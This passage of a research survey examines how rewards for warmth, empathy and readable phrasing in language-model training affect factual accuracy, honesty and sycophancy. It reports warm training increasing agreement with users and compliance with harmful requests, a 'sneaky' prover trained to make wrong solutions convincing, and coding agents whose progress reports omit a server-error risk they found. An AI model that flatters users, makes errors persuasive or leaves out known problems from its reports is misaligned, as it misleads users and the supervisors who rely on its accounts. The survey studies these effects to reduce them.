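Shi and colleagues' second experiment used 4,803 examples drawn from the same kinds of task as the tests. Uniformly warm training on these examples lowered average accuracy on the three factual tests by only 0.6 points. It also added little warmth to answers to a set of counselling questions, scored from 1 to 5. Two models gained 0.14 and 0.09 and the third lost 0.39, whereas warm ShareGPT training had raised two of the three by more than 0.8. But other empathy scorers, which Shi and colleagues trained themselves, rated the warm versions highest in nearly every comparison.

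Honesty under pressure was more sensitive to tone. Shi and colleagues also trained models to vary their tone by task, for example firm with mistaken users and warm with distressed ones. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, these models scored 3 to 29 points higher for honesty than the uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Firm replies to mistaken users probably also disagree more often, so the varied training probably taught some content along with the tone.

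### Reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy

The experiments closest to testing a style reward use reinforcement learning. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model talk to simulated users who were upset about something. Another language model played the user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100, with no term for correctness.

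A strong reward for making users feel better need not do much damage to mathematics or code. Of four versions of training with such a reward, the best raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8% to 76.6%, a difference of six problems. Its coding score rose from 26.7% to 28.0%, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4% to 68.6%. In the other three versions, the mathematics score fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points and the coding score rose.

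However, the study didn't test factual question answering or agreement with false beliefs, where the Oxford models did worst. A simulated user who wants comfort may also reward a reply that avoids an unwelcome correction. The reward changed the content of the replies as well as their phrasing. Praise and empathy became more frequent while advice stayed rare, and the replies moved from solving the user's problem towards sharing the user's feelings, which may be right for someone who wants support.

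Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment that rewarded empathy, with additional terms for length and response quality. Empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty about beliefs got worse, and sycophancy rose slightly. This is the most direct evidence here that a tone reward can reduce factual accuracy. However, it comes from a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the reward didn't score correctness separately. Shi and colleagues suggest testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

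### Warm replies to disagreeable users

If warmth and agreement go together because the training data pair them, different data might separate them. Cheung and Yang (2026) tested this in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ShareGPT exchanges so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm and calming, then trained the models on these exchanges.

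This method made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests than ordinary warm training did. All four models also became warmer than they were before training, although two were less warm than after ordinary warm training. When Cheung and Yang rewrote only the users' side, the models resisted harmful requests but gained little or no warmth on most measures, so both halves of the method seem to matter.

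The safety figures may partly reflect how replies were worded. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". A calming reply that apologises and then helps could therefore be counted as a refusal. In one of the paper's examples of a warm refusal, the model says it doesn't understand the harmful request and offers to help if the user explains further.

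Cheung and Yang tested knowledge only with MMLU, where scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points, and they give no figure for ordinary warm training for comparison. They didn't measure open-ended factual accuracy or sycophancy. Their method is a plausible way to weaken the link between warmth and compliance, but the study doesn't show that it would eliminate the factual losses in the Oxford study.

They also looked for the link between warmth and compliance inside the networks. They estimated a direction for each in the models' internal activations, then measured the cosine of the angle between the two. A value near 1 would mean that moving the activations towards warmth also moves them towards compliance. In Llama the cosine was 0.85 before training and 0.03 after, but ordinary warm training reduced it almost exactly as much as their method did. In the other three models it was below 0.1 from the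 start. The cosine therefore can't explain why one kind of training was safer than the other.

### Making a model sound less human

Cheng and colleagues changed tone in the opposite direction using Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 pairs from existing preference data, choosing pairs in which the preferred answer also sounded less human. The resulting model, DUMT, drops pleasantries such as "A great choice!" and starts with the information.

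DUMT scored 0.70 on RewardBench, compared with 0.65 for the original model and 0.67 for a model trained on 500 random preference pairs. RewardBench scores a model's choices between given answers, not the factual accuracy of the answers it writes. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure that accuracy separately.

Style also affects benchmark scores. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model trained to avoid sounding like a person can pick the right answer without checking any mathematics. DUMT did better on reasoning and worse on ordinary chat, where the preferred answers sound more human. A change in stylistic preference alone would produce the same pattern.

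Human judges preferred DUMT's answers 40% of the time and the original model's 36%, a difference that could be chance. This is decent evidence that a cooler tone needn't make answers less useful, which fits the Oxford cold control. It doesn't show whether added warmth makes answers worse.

### OpenAI's goblins

A style reward can also spread a habit to prompts the reward doesn't apply to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language.

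Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI audited the rewards used in training.

The audit compared outputs for the same task, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. For example, if outputs with "goblin" had an average reward of 0.82 on a task and the others averaged 0.72, the word's uplift on that task would be 0.10. Holding the task fixed matters because playful prompts might lead to both more goblins and higher scores, even if the word had no effect on the reward. Comparing within tasks also matches how GRPO works, since it calculates each output's advantage relative to other outputs for the same task.

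The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That figure doesn't show how much higher those outputs scored, but even a small, steady preference can accumulate over many updates.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had risen from 1% to 4% of Nerdy outputs, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% of other outputs. OpenAI concludes from this parallel rise that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It doesn't report a run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been a stronger test.

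Developers often use rollouts from one stage of training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can make a verbal tic harder to remove. Suppose a reward raises the tic's frequency from 1% of rollouts to 3%, and the next model is fine-tuned on those rollouts. That model may start near 3% before any reward is applied. Training it with the same reward can raise the rate further, and the tic can persist even without that reward.

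OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, even though GPT-5.5 never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding tool.

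The goblins are evidence that style spreads, but OpenAI reports no measurements of accuracy, so they don't show whether accuracy falls too. They suggest that a developer can't rely on confining a style reward to one personality by applying it only to that personality's prompts. A tic this odd is easy to notice, but a small increase in agreement with users could spread in the same way and attract far fewer complaints.

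### A new register from a reward for good arguments

Style can drift even when no reward term targets it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas. The 156 dilemmas came from classic novels, and a logic program had confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared every pair in both orders, and earned reward according to which arguments it judged better. A penalty discouraged arguments longer than others in the group.

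Over training, the answers came to sound more prescriptive. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, or 0.26 after adjusting for longer answers, while "because" and "though" became less common. The change appeared whichever ethical theory the prompt told the model to argue from, so it was mainly a change in style rather than a shift toward one theory.

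To find out whether the reward was responsible, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a broader version of the same-task comparison. They measured 101 features of the language and estimated how an answer's advantage varied with each feature among answers to the same prompt. In simplified form, with z as the feature's standardised value, the regression is

$$A_i = a + b\,z_i + \text{error}$$

A positive b means training favours answers with more of the feature. The largest b was 0.12 per standard deviation, for "must" and similar words. Half of the features that changed consistently across training runs were significantly linked to reward, and 82% of those moved in the rewarded direction. A developer can run this kind of audit without suspecting a particular word in advance, but it covers only the features someone chose to measure.

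After the style training, the model also gave more decisive answers on other tests. Reversing the order of the options in an ambiguous dilemma changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6%. This was a side effect, since the reward was not for consistency. On posts asking for personal advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The judgements themselves didn't improve. The model sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. That task has a reference answer, though it doesn't test factual recall.

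The changed register may not have caused that loss. The main run updated the model only on its visible answers. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also included its preliminary reasoning in the updates, the model recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points it had lost on fables. The register also shifted less in that run, so either the smaller shift or the different updates could explain the recovery. They trained each version only once, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

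## Training for correctness first and phrasing second

When correctness and style rewards train the same network, the style reward can unintentionally change the substance of answers. Developers can reduce this by training one model to get answers right and having another phrase them. With a single model, they can apply the style reward only to the final message or to particular words, or set the tone with instructions at run time. There is less evidence on these designs than on combined rewards, and most of it concerns length or ease of checking rather than tone.

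### The price of a checkable solution

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

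To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier when its prompt tells it to be helpful, and for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier when its prompt tells it to be sneaky. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, which makes it harder to fool in the next round.

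By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those from before training, and the solutions were much more often right. But training for correctness alone gave even higher accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 80% for correctness alone and 60% for the game, a gap called the legibility tax. This gap is an imperfect guide to how much accuracy is lost by training for tone, because a solution that skips a step is hard to check even if it is politely written.

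Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their setup exaggerated the tax, because the model worked out its answer in the same text that people had to check. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a readable justification.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee first trained Llama-2-7b-chat as a solver, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to restate the solver's solutions. A restatement lost 2 points if its final answer differed from the solver's, or if a small verifier scored it as less convincing than the average for its group. When the solver was right, the other restatements earned more the more convincing the verifier rated them.

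The trained solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A single prover trained for both aims got 22.3%. This gap probably overstates the advantage of splitting the work, because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of its low score.

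The design fully protects the solver from the translator's reward, which never changes the solver's weights. It requires training a solver, a translator and a verifier, and each reply takes two generations, one after the other. If a developer later trains the solver on the translator's replies, the solver could still pick up their style.

The translator can also make mistakes more persuasive. When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee penalize a convincing restatement, but with four restatements per group this penalty can't exceed about 1.7 points, while an unconvincing restatement loses 2. The translator therefore still does better by making the error sound fairly plausible.

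The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover the rest of the solution. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on human readers. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and shortening a solution can easily remove a condition.

### A rewrite that drops a condition

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites. The agent found that with certain custom user models, changing a password and then visiting from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

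A rewriter could lose the same warning. Suppose the solver writes, "The repair passes the tests. With some custom user models, though, changing a password and then visiting from another device causes a server error." The rewriter turns this into "Good news, the repair passes the tests!" Three possible checks give different results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the rewrite give the same test result? | Pass |
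| Does the original support every claim in the rewrite? | Pass |
| Can someone who reads only the rewrite say what happens after a password change with a custom user model? | Fail |

Only the last check detects the omission, because it tests whether the original's content appears in the rewrite. The second check is still needed to catch claims that the rewriter adds.

Xu and colleagues used questions like the last one to compare agents' reports with full records of their work. Across 4,799 questions on 37 coding tasks, a model scored 92.7% when it read the full records and 52.0% when it read only the reports. After 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the scores were still 91.9% and 57.1%. A good report leaves out many details, but the gap was still 36 points on questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor.

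These figures don't estimate a rewriter's error rate, because the agents were reporting their own work rather than rewriting a finished answer for tone. They do show that a fidelity check should look for facts that are mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. This was the most common fault, and a keyword search would miss it. Adding a bare mention of such facts made no measurable difference to scores, while adding the supporting evidence raised them by about 19 points more than the mention did.

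Developers often use weaker checks. *CoDA* (2025) rewards an agent's summary only if it contains the true answer, so a summary can omit the conditions attached to that answer and still earn the reward. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) turns calls to mathematical tools into written solutions for training. A judge model checks that each solution is mathematically equivalent to the tool's result, and if the check fails, the translator can retry up to three times.

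In a live product, the program can send the solver's original answer whenever a rewrite fails the check. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time and the rewriter introduces errors into 2% of its right answers. Accuracy falls to 88.2% without a check, but only to 89.55% if the check catches three quarters of those errors. The check needs at least one more model call, and after each false alarm the user gets a blunter reply than necessary.

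### Scoring the work and the message separately

Programs can often score an agent's result without reading the agent's prose. If a software repair passes hidden tests, the correctness score C is 1 regardless of how the agent describes the repair, and the style score S can depend only on the agent's final message.

But under GRPO, which gives every token the same advantage, a curt closing message can still make the steps that fixed the bug less likely. The developer also has to restrict the style advantage to the message:

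$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{C} + w\,m_{i,t}\,A_i^{S}$$

Here A^C and A^S are the correctness and style advantages, and m is 1 for tokens in the final message and 0 for all others. Suppose a rollout has a correctness advantage of +0.58 and a style advantage of −1.73, with w = 0.5. If the style advantage applied to every token, every token would get −0.29. With m, only the tokens in the final message get −0.29, and the earlier tokens, which produced the right result, get +0.58.

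The restriction takes almost no compute if the program can tell where the message starts. Even with it, the message can misdescribe the work, and the same network produces both.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate rewards for communication and coding style alongside the reward for completing programming tasks. During training, the model sometimes began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and Cursor added further rewards when such habits appeared. Cursor also doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which avoids the exaggerated penalty seen in Example A. Cursor doesn't report a run without the communication rewards, so their effect on task success is unknown.

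The same report describes how, on long tasks, the model summarises its own progress and continues from the summary, and the final reward applies to every summary along the way. A summary that drops a necessary fact tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. No later step depends on the closing message, so the final reward doesn't test its accuracy in this way. A developer has to reward that accuracy directly, for example with questions drawn from the record of the work.

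Other laboratories separate correctness from style in their plans more than in their training stages. *GLM-5* (2026) divides general reinforcement learning into three aims: foundational correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. It uses responses written by human experts as examples of style. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), supervised fine-tuning teaches formatting and reasoning style, but the final reinforcement-learning stage combines reward models, verifiers and task success.

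Training one network in stages avoids the second generation pass that a translator needs, but a later stage can undo the gains of an earlier one. Fine-tuning on Spanish reasoning similarly lowered accuracy in *ReasonXL*. A developer who trains for phrasing last therefore needs to retest accuracy.

### Penalising the flattery and not the answer

Training can also assign credit to part of a message instead of the whole. Suppose four rollouts answer the leap-year question, three of them correctly, and two of the correct ones open with "Good question!", which the developer wants to discourage. The developer could subtract 0.5 from the reward of each flattering answer, or calculate advantages from correctness alone and then subtract 1 from the advantage of the flattering words.

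| Rollout | Penalty on whole answer: all words | Penalty on flattery only: opening | Penalty on flattery only: rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, flattering (two rollouts) | 0 | −0.42 | +0.58 |
| Right, no flattery | +1.41 | none | +0.58 |
| Wrong, no flattery | −1.41 | none | −1.73 |

The policy learns nothing from two of its three right answers when the penalty applies to the whole answer, but it learns from all three with the narrower penalty, which still makes flattery less likely. In a group with only one right answer, flattery in that answer would get +0.73 despite the penalty, but this should average out over many groups if flattery is unrelated to correctness.

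The best test of this idea concerns length. In a system by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, the first token of each response selects either long reasoning or a short answer. A reward for efficiency applies only to the token that selects long reasoning, while correctness counts for every token. If a_short and a_long are the accuracies of the two modes on a prompt, the extra reward for choosing long reasoning is

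$$r = -\left[\alpha(a_{\text{short}} - \gamma) + (1-\alpha)(a_{\text{short}} - a_{\text{long}})\right]$$

where γ is the accuracy expected of short answers and α balances the two parts. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, a prompt that both modes solve 95% of the time gives −0.075, a slight push towards short answers. If short answers succeed 20% of the time and long reasoning 70%, the reward is +0.55.

The table shows averages over seven tests for a 7-billion-parameter model.

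| Training | Where the length reward applies | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a length reward | Nowhere | 63.3 | 1,540 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | Whole answer | 61.0 | 1,299 |
| ADaPT | Mode token | 62.7 | 1,031 |
| ADaPT, always using long reasoning | Mode token | 63.7 | 1,569 |

The last row suggests that the efficiency reward didn't damage the model's ability to reason at length. Accuracy can still fall when the model answers a hard problem in the short mode. On olympiad problems, ADaPT scored 35.8%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO without a length reward and 36.5% for the whole-answer penalty. ADaPT also needs examples of both modes, rollouts split evenly between them, and a special update rule for the first token, because GRPO's usual clipping left that token with little or no learning signal.

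Whether a reply opens with a greeting can depend on one early choice, but its register depends on the wording throughout. Even redundant reasoning is hard to mark word by word, according to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), which penalises the number of reasoning steps instead. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) trains another model to find where the right answer first appears, then lowers the advantage only for the reasoning after that point. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalises even fewer tokens. When a right answer runs longer than an efficient right answer in the same group, it penalises only the excess tokens where the policy was uncertain about the next token. A judge could mark flattery or repeated apologies in a similar way, but the words that make a reply cold would be harder to identify.

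*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) comes closer to training phrasing. It multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that is higher for evidence from an image or video and lower for filler and hedges such as "maybe". Removing the weights lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points on three tests. But the weights are never negative, so they don't make filler less likely in a right answer. Training reinforces filler less when the answer is right and discourages it less when the answer is wrong.

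Simply dividing an existing reward more finely doesn't help. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) spreads a preference reward over sentences and then over tokens, while *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Shapley values, which credit each part of a text with its average contribution to the total. If the reward model gives flattery high scores, either method could credit the flattery.

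### Leaving tone to run time

The easiest option is to train for correctness and ask for a tone in the system prompt. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so a developer can change the tone for one product without affecting another. But tone instructions can still reduce accuracy, as requests for warmth did in the Oxford study.

Instructions to be direct need particular care. Kulkarni and Fazli's model scored 56.9% on a test of learning from professional videos when it chose its own reasoning mode, but 49.7% when forced into its direct mode, which restricts the reasoning as well as the reply. It is safer to let the model solve the problem without any tone instruction, then ask it in a second call to rephrase the result. This needs no extra training, but it requires a second generation and the same fidelity check as a trained translator.

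A program can also change the probabilities of particular words as the model writes. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested this on reasoning models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. The method subtracts a fixed amount λ from the scores of 50 tokens associated with hesitation, which multiplies their odds relative to unlisted tokens by e^(−λ), or about 0.37 when λ = 1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% without lowering average accuracy. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect.

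That result applies to reasoning. The method would be riskier in a final reply because the list includes "but", "however" and "perhaps", which often introduce conditions the reader needs. A benchmark that checks only the final answer wouldn't detect the loss of those conditions.
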